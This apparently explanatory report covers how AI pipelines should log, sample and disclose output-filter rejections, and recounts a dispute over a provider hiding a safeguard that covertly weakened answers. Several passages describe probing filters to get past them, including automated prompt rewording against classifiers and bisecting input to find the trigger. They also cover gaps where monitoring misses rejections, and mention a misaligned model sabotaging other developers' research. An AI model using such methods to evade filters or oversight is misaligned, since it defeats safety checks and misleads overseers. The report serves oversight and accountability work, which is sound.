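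Retries also work for a different reason in ordinary software. Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) reported that faults in production software are often transient, so the same program may well succeed on a second try. A filter rejection, however, often comes from something in the request that is still there on the second attempt, like the threat in the support ticket. Avižienis and colleagues note that a recurring error is a sign that the fault isn't intermittent. Similarly, if a filter rejects one draft and passes the next from the same prompt, the rejection may have been due to chance, but several rejections in a row point to the request or to an overly strict rule. An overseer can tell these cases apart only with a record of every attempt, including whether the prompt changed.

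Intent weakens the analogy further. A person trying to get around a filter can reword the request after each rejection, whereas worn memory doesn't respond to being corrected. Reliability engineers do study deliberate faults, and Avižienis and colleagues mention someone heating memory chips with a hairdryer to cause errors that break a computer's security. Still, an error rate measured under ordinary use is little help in predicting what a determined attacker will achieve. Counting rejections remains worthwhile, preferably by account, though unlike a log of corrected bits, the record can reveal something about a person.

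The acceptance test is also less reliable. Error-correcting memory always detects a single wrong bit, while a filter sometimes rejects safe drafts and accepts dangerous ones. In the earlier Monday example, about a third of the rejected drafts were safe, so rejections well outnumbered real dangers. The nuclear distinction between valid and invalid activations applies well to filters, provided somebody reviews enough rejections to tell the two apart.

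A count of zero rejections is the hardest to interpret, because the filter may have had nothing to reject or may have stopped working. Plants regularly test their shutdown systems for the same reason, since a working system that hasn't been needed can look the same from the control room as one that has failed. A low number of rejections is therefore reassuring only if someone has recently checked that the filter still rejects what it should.

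## What should be logged, and who should receive it?

A pipeline should write one record for each attempt, as soon as the filter decides. If it waits until the request ends, it may keep only the last decision, as the simple loop shown earlier does. The two records for the Monday report could look like this.

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | mon-0412 | mon-0412 |
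| Attempt | 1 | 2 |
| Parent step | draft_report | draft_report |
| Serving model | model-a | model-a |
| Filter version | output-filter 3.2 | output-filter 3.2 |
| Policy version | 17 | 17 |
| Decision | rejected | passed |
| Reason category | violence | none |
| Score (rejects at 0.50) | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Action taken | regenerate with reason | deliver |
| Final outcome | delivered after recovery | delivered after recovery |

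The pipeline writes the first record before the request has a final outcome, so it has to add the outcome later, for example in a separate event for the whole request. A record that never gets an outcome probably means the pipeline crashed or part of the log is missing.

The filter and its policy need separate version numbers because a team can change the policy without changing the software. When Uber puts a policy into use, it copies the rules into a snapshot that later edits don't affect, according to Pal and colleagues. A version number in an old record can then identify the exact rules that applied.

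The score lets a safety team estimate the effect of a different threshold without rerunning the filter. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, the first draft would have passed. The decision field also needs a third value for attempts that the filter didn't check, because otherwise an outage could look like a series of passes.

### Three measures from the same records

Suppose the company runs 1,000 reports in a night, with up to three attempts each.

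| Requests | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 972 | passed | – | – | delivered |
| 24 | rejected | passed | – | recovered |
| 1 | rejected | rejected | passed | recovered |
| 3 | rejected | rejected | rejected | visible block |

The filter checked 1,032 drafts and rejected 35, so the attempt block rate is 3.4%. The pipeline recovered 25 requests. Three requests ended in a rejection that the caller could see, so the visible block rate is 0.3%. If the pipeline had stored only the last decision for each request, the log would contain only those three rejections, and nobody could calculate the attempt block rate or the number of recovered requests.

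Operators can also use the counts to check the log. Every rejection leads to another attempt, except the last one on a failed request. The number of attempts should therefore equal the requests plus the rejections minus the visible blocks, or 1,000 + 35 − 3 = 1,032. If the totals don't match, some records are missing, or the pipeline also retried after technical errors and didn't count those retries separately.

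### Traces and spans

The trace that links these records consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, with a name, a start and end time, some attributes and the identifier of the span that it belongs to. The Monday trace could look like this:

```
monday_report                status: success
├─ fetch_tickets
├─ attempt 1
│  ├─ chat model-a           finish reason: stop
│  └─ output-filter          decision: rejected (violence)
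└─ attempt 2
   ├─ chat model-a           finish reason: stop
   └─ output-filter          decision: passed
```

Only one span shows that anything unusual happened. Both model calls and the request finished normally, so a program that searched for errors or odd finish reasons would find nothing.

When a sub-agent writes the ticket summary, its spans appear in this tree only if the software passes the trace's identifier with the call. Otherwise they form a separate trace, and an overseer has to match the two by time or content.

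### What OpenTelemetry specifies

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions, agreed names for spans and attributes, so that one monitoring tool can read data from many programs. Its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

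OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list the project kept before the move, has attributes for models, token counts, tools and agents, but none for a filter's decision or a retry after a rejection. None of its nine standard operation names covers a filter check. Wang's overview of the new repository mentions new planning and memory operations but no filter decisions. As of August 2026, developers apparently had no standard way to record a rejection, though the new repository could add one at any time.

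Some existing attributes come close. The finish reason can show a rejection by the model's provider, but not one by a company's own filter that runs after the model has finished. The requested and responding model names can show a fallback, but not its cause. Evaluation results also have attributes for a score, an explanation and a label such as "pass" or "fail". A developer could use these for the first Monday draft, but they don't show what the pipeline did next, so a rejection would look like a failed quality test that never blocks anything.

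The error attributes may not record a rejection either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an error type only if the operation ended in an error, and a rejection with a success code may not count as an error.

Ordinary web requests have stable rules for recording retries. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommends one span per attempt where possible, plus a count of how often the client resent the request. When the pipeline regenerates output, it makes a new request with a new prompt instead of resending the old one, so the count would restart at zero.

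Vendors have filled the gap with their own attributes. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* documents the spans of NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding filters to a pipeline. Each filter that runs gets a span with its type and name. In the library's newer, experimental engine, the span also has a `rail.stop` attribute set to true if the filter blocked the request. The attribute is absent if the filter didn't block it, so a search for `rail.stop = false` would find no passes.

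A Microsoft tracing module covers more of the Monday record. It attaches the filter's span to the operation the filter protects, and can store the decision, the reason, and findings with a category, severity and score. In Microsoft's example, the span starts with the decision "allow", and the program changes it to "deny" after the evaluation. If the program crashed in between, the span would presumably still show "allow" although the filter never reached a decision. Starting with a value that means "undecided" would be safer.

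A dashboard built for NVIDIA's attributes won't show rejections logged in Microsoft's format. A company that uses both could translate them into its own record format, but it may have to update the translation, since NVIDIA warns that the conventions it follows can still change.

### How sampling discards recovered rejections

Large services produce more traces than their operators want to store, so the operators keep a sample. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the start of a request, usually at random. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the trace's spans have arrived and can base the decision on their contents. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that head sampling alone can't guarantee that every trace with an error will be kept. The same is true of traces with a filter rejection, because the filter hasn't run when the sampler decides.

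A common tail-sampling rule keeps every trace with an error. On the night described above, four possible rules would keep the following traces on average.

| Rule | All traces kept | Recovered requests kept (of 25) | Visible blocks kept (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 50 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Failed requests only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Failed requests and a random 5% of the rest | 53 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Every trace with a rejection and a random 5% of the rest | 77 | 25 | 3 |

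Keeping only failed requests discards every recovered rejection, including the one behind the Monday report. It could also discard the visible blocks if the pipeline doesn't mark them as errors. OpenTelemetry gave an example of this rule in a 2022 blog post and pointed out that a random sample of other traces can reveal further problems. But a 5% sample would miss about 24 of the 25 recovered requests.

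The last rule keeps only 24 more traces than the third. Tail sampling can select traces by an attribute's value, so the rule is easy to write once the filter records its decision as an attribute. The sampler must receive the filter's span before deciding whether to keep the trace, which may not happen if a slow sub-agent sends its spans late.

An operator shouldn't calculate rates directly from the kept traces. Under the last rule, 28 of the 77 kept traces (36%) contain a rejection, but only 2.8% of all requests do. The operator can count rejections before sampling, or weight each randomly kept trace by 20.

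### What to return and what to report separately

The sales program doesn't need the whole record. A response like this would be enough for it to flag the report:

```
{
  "text": "Account report: ...",
  "request": "mon-0412",
  "model": "model-a",
  "recovered": true,
  "attempts": 2
}
```

The recovered flag means that the filter rejected something before the pipeline produced the answer. The attempt count helps the caller decide how much to trust the answer, since one that passes on the third try can be much riskier than one that passes on the first. The count can't replace the flag, because retries after server errors also increase the count. The model name helps the caller detect sticky routing, which involves no new rejection.

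The pipeline should include these fields in every response, even when the values are `false` and 1. Otherwise, the caller couldn't tell a report generated without rejections from one produced by an older version of the pipeline that doesn't report rejections.

When several steps contribute to an answer, their flags should be combined by ordinary code rather than by a model. If the ticket summary took two attempts and the final draft took one, the report's flag should still be true.

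This response leaves out the reason category, the score and the rejected text. Some operators have reason to withhold these details, which can help someone get around the filter. The sales manager can use the request identifier to ask someone who can see more of the details.

Overseers should receive the full records by a separate route, much as memory hardware reports a corrected error to the operating system rather than the program. The filter, or the code directly around it, should send each record. If the application sent it at the end of the request instead, a broad exception handler could cause the record to be lost.

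An operator mostly needs rejection counts by filter and policy version, while a safety team needs individual records grouped by account, and sometimes the rejected text. An outside evaluator needs the rejections that occurred during its own tests. Raw records aren't enough for the operator, because someone reading transcripts one at a time would hardly notice that the block rate had doubled. Redpanda, for example, has no dedicated dashboard for blocked requests and directs people to transcripts and the audit log.

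### Counting refusals and fallback answers

Anthropic recommends an alarm on the gap between refusals and fallback answers, but sticky routing can make that alarm unreliable, as described earlier. Chains of several models cause another problem. If each model that declines counts as one refusal, each request affects the gap as follows.

| What happened | Refusals | Fallback answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
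| The fallback model answered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The program named no fallback model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two models declined and a third answered | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both available models declined | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sticky routing sent a later turn to the fallback model | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The gap can grow by 1 whether a request got no answer or a third model answered it. The developer can separate these cases by grouping events by request and counting the requests that had a refusal but no answer.

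To identify a fallback answer, a counter needs to check that the list of attempts has a `fallback_message` entry and that the response isn't a refusal. Anthropic suggests looking for the entry, but when every model declines, the last refusal has it too, so a counter that checked only for the entry would record a fallback answer where there was none. Anthropic's example code makes both checks.

The gap measures how often recovery fails, so even a large change in the filter's behavior may not affect it. If the filter rejected 300 of the night's first drafts instead of 28, and a fallback model answered all 300 requests, the gap would be zero. The operator therefore needs a second alarm on the attempt block rate.

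### Silence and test rejections

An unusually low number of rejections should also raise an alarm. At a rejection rate of 2.8%, a night with 1,000 reports and no rejections would occur by chance less than once in a trillion nights. A smaller company that runs 20 reports a day would see no rejections on 57% of days. To keep the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, it would have to wait for about 240 reports in a row without a rejection, which would take 12 days. Real rejections tend to cluster, which makes quiet periods longer, so the wait should be longer too.

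Operators can detect a skipped filter sooner by counting passes than by counting rejections. Every delivered report should have a record that the filter passed it, so the first report without one shows that the filter didn't run. This works even for a filter that almost never rejects anything.

Without such a check, how much an operator notices depends on how the service handles failures. Redpanda's gateway rejects the request with an error if it can't complete a filter check, except on Amazon Bedrock, where Bedrock runs the filter. But Redpanda also lists less noticeable reasons why a filter may not act. Somebody may have disabled it, switched off one of its policies or forgotten to connect it to the model provider. Some requests may also bypass the gateway. These requests don't appear in the gateway's log, so an operator would have to compare the log with the provider's count of requests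 to detect them.

Matching passes to reports can't detect a filter that runs and passes everything. For that, the operator needs regular test rejections, which also show whether the reporting path works. One way to test the Monday pipeline is to replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns a fixed draft containing a threat and then a harmless one. The tester checks that:

- the filter rejects the first draft and passes the second;
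- the caller receives a recovered flag and an attempt count of two;
- both records reach the overseer's log with the right category;
- a test alarm reaches the person on duty.

The stub makes the result repeatable and avoids sending violent prompts to the provider, which might flag the account. Measuring the filter's accuracy takes a large set of planted cases rather than one test draft.

The operator should run the test on every path that real requests use. For example, NVIDIA's experimental engine emits no spans when a program calls its synchronous check function, even with tracing turned on. If the application hasn't set up a component to receive spans, the library discards them all without an error. In both cases, the filter could be working while the overseer sees no spans from it.

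Test records need a label, like other planted cases. OpenTelemetry's web conventions include an optional attribute for synthetic traffic, which can be set to `test`. The filter shouldn't receive the label, in case it treats labelled drafts differently. Reported block rates should exclude the tests, because a test every 15 minutes adds 96 rejections a day to the 35 real ones.

### When logging exposes secrets

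Logs for a pipeline of this size need little storage. At half a kilobyte each, the night's 1,032 records take up about half a megabyte. Storing every prompt and draft as well, at around 3,000 tokens per attempt, would bring the total to about 12 megabytes. The bigger concern is that the logs could become another copy of sensitive data, often in a system that more people can open.

LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes a leak of access keys through logged filter results. Companies can attach their own filters to the LiteLLM gateway, which logs what each filter returns. Some filters returned the entire request object instead of only a decision. That object included headers with access keys in plain text, which LiteLLM didn't remove before logging. The keys could then appear in spend logs, which administrators could read, and in traces, which anyone with access to the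 monitoring system could read.

LiteLLM rated the leak's severity as high and listed its duration as unknown. The leak affected only installations with a custom filter that returned this data, and it didn't let callers get past the gateway's own access checks. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.82.3 and advised affected customers to replace any exposed keys and restrict access to their logs.

A fixed record like the one for the Monday report would have prevented this, provided the logging code copied only the named fields. Removing known secrets from a larger object is riskier, because it misses any secret that nobody listed. OpenTelemetry recommends the safer approach for web headers, which is to record only those a developer has explicitly chosen.

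A cache can leak the same kind of data. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) is a design record for a software extension that connects language models to the content management system TYPO3. Its filters can allow a response, redact part of it, retry once, require human approval or deny it. In the design of 18 July, the filters formed the outermost layer of the pipeline, so each response passed through a caching layer before it reached them. If the model repeated a password, the cache stored the original text for 24 hours, possibly on shared storage, before a filter masked the password. The caller saw the masked version and had no reason to suspect that the original had been stored.

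Netresearch moved the filters inside the caching layers the next day. This also improved retries, which previously could return the cached response that the filter had just rejected instead of calling the model again.

According to the design record, the extension's telemetry counts a denied response as a successful run by the provider, because the provider did respond. This keeps the provider's failure rate accurate, but the operator needs a separate count of denials. The filters don't check streamed responses, so a count of zero denials for those wouldn't show whether any should have been denied.

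### Keeping rejected text

Rejected drafts are often the most sensitive texts in a pipeline. The first Monday draft, for example, might name the driver and the customer and quote the threat. But a safety team has the most reason to read rejected drafts, because it can't tell correct rejections from false alarms without the text of at least a sample.

OpenTelemetry makes the recording of prompts and answers optional and warns that they probably contain personal data. Wang recommends that, before turning recording on, operators decide who may read this content, where it may go and how long to keep it. NVIDIA also leaves content recording off by default, but in its experimental engine the same setting controls whether the written reason for a block is recorded. An operator who doesn't want to store customers' messages therefore loses the reason and keeps only the filter's name. A category from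 a fixed list, such as "violence", could be logged without storing messages because it contains none of the customer's text.

Pal and colleagues report that Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no prompts or responses. When Uber keeps text for debugging or for improving the filter, it takes a sample, shortens or redacts it, restricts access and deletes it after a set period.

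The company in the Monday example could keep its attempt records for a year and one in ten rejected drafts for 30 days. With 35 rejections a night, it would hold about 105 drafts at any time. Reviewers would add their verdict to the attempt record, so the company would still have the accuracy figures after it deleted the text. If a sales manager complained after six weeks, the company could still see that the filter had rejected a draft for violence, but not what the draft contained.

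That plan would also discard nine in ten drafts that quote a real threat, and the police might need one of them. The company could keep every draft in the most serious categories, stored separately from the random sample so that they don't bias the accuracy estimates. A reviewer would also need permission to move a draft to a case file before its deletion date. The company could redact the driver's name to protect the driver, but it would have to leave the threat in so that the reviewer could judge the draft.

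Storing a keyed hash of each ticket instead of the ticket itself could show that the same ticket had caused rejections four weeks in a row. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that nobody can recompute without a secret key. But reviewers couldn't use the hash to judge whether the rejections were correct.

Some companies buy access to models under a zero-retention contract, in which the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after responding, usually with exceptions for legal duties or misuse. The provider then can't be expected to produce a rejected draft later, so the company has to record the rejection category and the number of attempts when the response arrives. The contract doesn't by itself limit the company's own logs, but the company may have made the same promise to its customers. In that case, it could have a second filter or a reviewer check the draft immediately and store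 only the verdict.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may pose a risk, and help both the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system) monitor it.

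Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system and report certain risks to the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the Act doesn't yet require any company to keep these logs.

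The Act doesn't list filter rejections among the events to record. Its only detailed minimum list is for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and covers matters such as the period of use and the database searched. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A rejection that reveals a dangerous output in a high-risk system would be hard to justify leaving out, since it points to the kind of risk that Article 12 is about. It is less clear whether every false alarm belongs in the log, or whether the rejected text counts as part of it. If the text counts, deleting it after 30 days could conflict with the six-month minimum.

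A sales report about a business customer probably isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't cover the Monday pipeline. They probably would if the company used the same pipeline to assess job applicants. Even then, the logging articles would require a record for providers and deployers, but wouldn't require a recovered flag in the response to the caller.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. A single rejected draft would rarely count as a serious incident, but a provider that keeps no records of rejections might find it harder to reconstruct one.

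## Should a rejection ever be hidden from the caller?

The recovered flag suggested for the Monday report gives the sales program very little information, but some providers might want to withhold even that. Anthropic withheld it for one kind of request in June 2026, explained why, and reversed the decision within about two days.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which could help train a rival model). If one of these filters rejected a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. In the launch post, Anthropic listed these three areas and promised to tell users about every switch. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post left out a fourth safeguard. Anthropic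 disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

The fourth safeguard applied to work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building infrastructure to train a model across many computers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or adjusting a small part of its parameters.

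Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since companies that build models tend to be heavy users.

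The objections concerned both the secrecy and the restriction itself. In Goldman's report, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, a complaint that a notice wouldn't address. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, but asked why AI research didn't have one too.

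On 10 June Anthropic announced that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that API callers would get a reason. "You will see this every time it happens," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company replaced the disputed passage on 11 June. Lambert wrote that the change met a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

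Anthropic hid only one of Fable 5's safeguards, the one for frontier model development. It weakened answers without switching models, and the system card disclosed it. Some news reports gave the impression that Anthropic had hidden all the safeguards or had secretly switched models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, under a restriction missing from the documentation. The difference matters for detection because a caller may be able to spot a switch from the model name, but can't use the name to spot a weakened answer from the model they asked for.

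### The case for hiding

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives.

Probing means sending a request, seeing whether the filter rejects it, rewording it and trying again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this. The method changes a prompt step by step based on whether the filter flags it, and has produced prompts that get past Anthropic's classifiers on many different requests.

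An attacker learns much less from each attempt when a safeguard is hidden. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of some set of programming tasks, but only 60% when a hidden safeguard weakens it. An attacker would need one attempt to find out whether a certain wording triggered a visible filter. To detect the hidden safeguard, the attacker would have to run about 64 tasks with that wording and 64 with a harmless one to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

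Hiding rejections can also benefit honest callers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, explains that a filter callers can probe must also reject many requests close to the forbidden ones, or a slight rewording would get past it. A filter that is hard to probe can drop most of this margin, so it mistakenly denies fewer people access to the better model.

Another argument for hiding rejections is that many people just want an answer, and a notice about a draft they never saw may confuse them. About a third of the rejections in the earlier Monday figures were false alarms, so a sales manager who investigated every notice would often find nothing wrong. A notice may also make someone who asks an innocent question about a disease feel accused.

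The argument about probing is weaker than it looks in the Fable case. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, and such adversaries have the resources to run 128 tasks. They would still need a harmless wording for comparison, which may be hard to find if they have never seen the model at full strength. But an honest researcher with a single project couldn't run the test, so secrecy mainly disadvantages callers with few resources.

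*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if silence is the better defense, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's own explanation suggests that it chose silence so it could launch before it had a robust filter for AI research. If so, a visible filter would have served the purpose if Anthropic had waited or accepted more false positives.

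### The case against hiding

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to code a new training method and the standard method it is meant to beat. If a hidden safeguard weakened only the code for the standard method, the new one would look better than it is. A colleague who repeated the comparison a month later might get the opposite result because Anthropic had adjusted its detection, and neither could find out why. Evaluators would be worse off than with fallbacks, because they couldn't tell which tasks to score separately.

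With a notice, the researcher could have used another company's model or written the code by hand. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models at launch, and under the hidden safeguard a customer would have paid that price without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately made the answer worse.

Users also can't report a false positive they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more precise, and that hiding a filter removes both this information and much of the pressure to improve it. The filter's scope could also grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

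A hidden safeguard can make users suspicious about far more requests than it affects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the 0.03% of requests that Anthropic expected its safeguard to affect with a hypothetical 3% that users worry it might have affected. At most one in 100 of those worries would be justified, but the other 99 users would have no way to rule out interference. The review concludes that openly rejecting ten times as many requests would do less damage.

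Hidden interventions also make faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, but that the launched version didn't increase the model's apparent distress, which was what Anthropic was tracking. A customer who encountered such a failure couldn't have told whether a safeguard or a bug caused it. The same system card describes the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. Those developers would find such sabotage harder to recognize if they already expected Anthropic to weaken some answers.

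*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* raises a fair objection to demands for complete visibility. Every company trains its models to avoid some outputs, and users get no notice when this affects an answer. Often the company doesn't know exactly what the training has suppressed. A filter, however, makes a definite decision at a definite moment, so the software can report it with almost no extra work. Testers can also measure the effects of training on a fixed model, whereas a filter's decisions can depend on the account or change overnight.

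### Did visibility bring more false positives?

When Anthropic announced the change, it conceded that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. According to the revised system card, Anthropic had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

There is little later evidence on whether this happened. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The commenter thought the answer was good and would have missed the switch without the notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, frontier model development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates by September 2026.

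Anthropic gave no number, and most rejections can be mistaken even when the false-positive rate is low, as the figures for Claude Code's command filter showed. The June estimate of 0.03% included both correct and mistaken interventions, so outsiders can't compare the hidden safeguard with its replacement.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. On 7 August it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The case shows that Anthropic could launch early with a visible filter and narrow it later, although people with harmless biology questions had a frustrating two months. Because the filter was visible from the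 start, we can't tell from this case whether visibility causes false positives.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025, though it was switching models to improve the answers. On 2 September it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, subscribers who had picked the older GPT-4o noticed replies that seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on 27 September that OpenAI was testing the new routing, which worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

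Preventing probing was hardly a reason to hide the routing here, since few people would work out how to evade it except to get GPT-4o back. Tact is a better reason, because a person in distress might take a notice as the company judging them. But many of these users had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, and a sudden, unexplained change of tone could also upset them. A small label with the model's name would probably have been less intrusive than a warning.

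Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. It also depends on the model giving the right name, which it can get wrong unless the surrounding software supplies it. A user who wanted to look back over a month of conversations would have had to ask after every message.

Both companies had disclosed a general policy without marking the individual answers it affected. A general disclosure lets people object to the policy, as they did in both cases, but it doesn't help them judge a particular answer.

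### Current notices

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude's apps now show the user a notice each time they switch models, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A rejection then pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or choose another model. Users who prefer an uninterrupted answer can therefore leave switching on and still see the notice.

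The notice is particularly useful when the user did nothing to trigger the filter. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user could ask for a summary of a folder and get an answer from a weaker model because of one document in it, much as a single support ticket caused the rejection in the Monday pipeline.

Anthropic tells users that editing a message before retrying often helps. Attackers probe filters the same way, so the company evidently accepts some probing in order to keep rejections visible. In June, early rejections were free and didn't count against rate limits. Anthropic now charges for some of them, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention. But at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 probes of 500 tokens each would cost only $50, so rate limits and account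 suspensions probably deter a well-funded attacker more.

OpenAI's practice has been less uniform. When it changed ChatGPT's routing in October 2025, it continued to name the model on request. In Codex, the banner quoted earlier mentioned slower responses but not a different model.

### The caller and the overseer

The arguments for hiding rejections apply only to what the caller sees, so they give a provider no reason to hide rejections from its own safety team. Attackers learn from the responses they receive, and logging a rejection internally doesn't change those responses. It doesn't interrupt the user's answer either.

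Pipelines sometimes return a detailed error to the caller for each rejection but keep no log. If the Monday pipeline did this, a person testing the filter would get precise feedback while the company's safety team saw nothing. It would be safer to log every rejection and tell the caller nothing, and usually better still to log every rejection and tell the caller only that it happened.

The two questions are harder to separate when the caller and the provider are different companies. The customer's own overseers receive only what the provider's interface returns. When Anthropic hid its safeguard from callers, it also hid it from every customer's safety team and outside evaluators.

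According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, many critics were confident the true share of affected traffic was well above 0.03%. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have checked that figure and read a sample of the affected requests without giving attackers anything useful. This would have made the hidden safeguard more accountable, but the researcher comparing two training methods still wouldn't have known which code to distrust.

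### Between full notice and silence

A provider can tell the caller about a rejection without revealing everything about it. The options for what to reveal differ in how much they help people who are probing the filter, debugging a pipeline, or trying to hold the provider to account.

| What the caller receives | Help with probing | Help with debugging | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, category and score | High, because the score reveals near misses | High | Callers can contest a decision and its grounds |
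| Flag and category | Moderate | Good | Callers can contest a decision and its grounds |
| Flag only | Moderate | Shows which answers to check, but not why | Callers can count and report rejections |
| Flag after one day | Lower | Too late for an answer already in use | Callers can count and report rejections |
| Monthly totals | Low | Very little | Callers can follow trends but not contest a decision |
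| Full detail for approved callers only | Depends on the vetting | High for them, none for others | Uneven |
| Nothing | Lowest | None | Only through an auditor |

Probing a filter and debugging a rejection are hard to separate because they often involve the same steps. Suppose one sentence in a 1,000-sentence file triggers the filter. A developer or an attacker can find it in about ten attempts by submitting half of the file, seeing whether the filter rejects it, and then halving the part that contains the sentence. Both only need to know whether the filter rejected the text, so leaving out the reason protects the filter less than one might expect.

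Revealing the category of a rejection helps the honest caller more than an attacker. Someone trying to write malware already knows why the request was rejected, but the sales manager doesn't know that a ticket contains a threat. A score is riskier to reveal. If a rewording lowers it from 0.91 to 0.84, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the filter rejected both versions. For most pipelines, the best compromise seems to be to flag the rejection to the caller immediately with a broad category. The score and rejected text can stay with the overseer.

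Delaying flags slows down anyone who needs one result before choosing the next attempt. If flags arrived a day later, the ten halvings would take ten days. An attacker could instead submit all 1,000 sentences separately on the first day, but a safety team would notice that many submissions more easily. The delay would also affect the company, which would learn about the Monday report on Tuesday, after the sales manager might have acted on it.

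Totals can show the company that recoveries have become more common, but not which reports to reread. If it learned that the pipeline had recovered 750 of its 30,000 reports in a month, it could ask why the number had doubled. An attacker could still learn something from exact totals by sending only one kind of prompt for a month. Rounding the totals would reduce this risk but make them nearly useless to a small customer.

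Explaining rejections only to approved callers is attractive because it distinguishes between people instead of requests. Anthropic's verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences also do this, but they relax the filters for approved users instead of explaining rejections to them. The approach leaves out students and small companies that can't easily prove who they are, and somebody could steal an approved account. It works better alongside a rejection flag that every caller receives than as a replacement for one.

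An account under investigation for serious misuse may be a narrow exception. Banks avoid warning customers whom they have reported for suspected money laundering, and a model provider could have similar grounds for delaying a rejection notice. The delay should have an end date and a record of who approved it. Even then, the provider could withhold the dangerous content instead of delivering a deliberately faulty answer that somebody might rely on.

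### A duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement covers the facts behind the decision, the rule the content broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. According to the Act's preamble, the restrictions that require a statement include shadow banning, in which a platform makes a user's posts harder to find without the user knowing.

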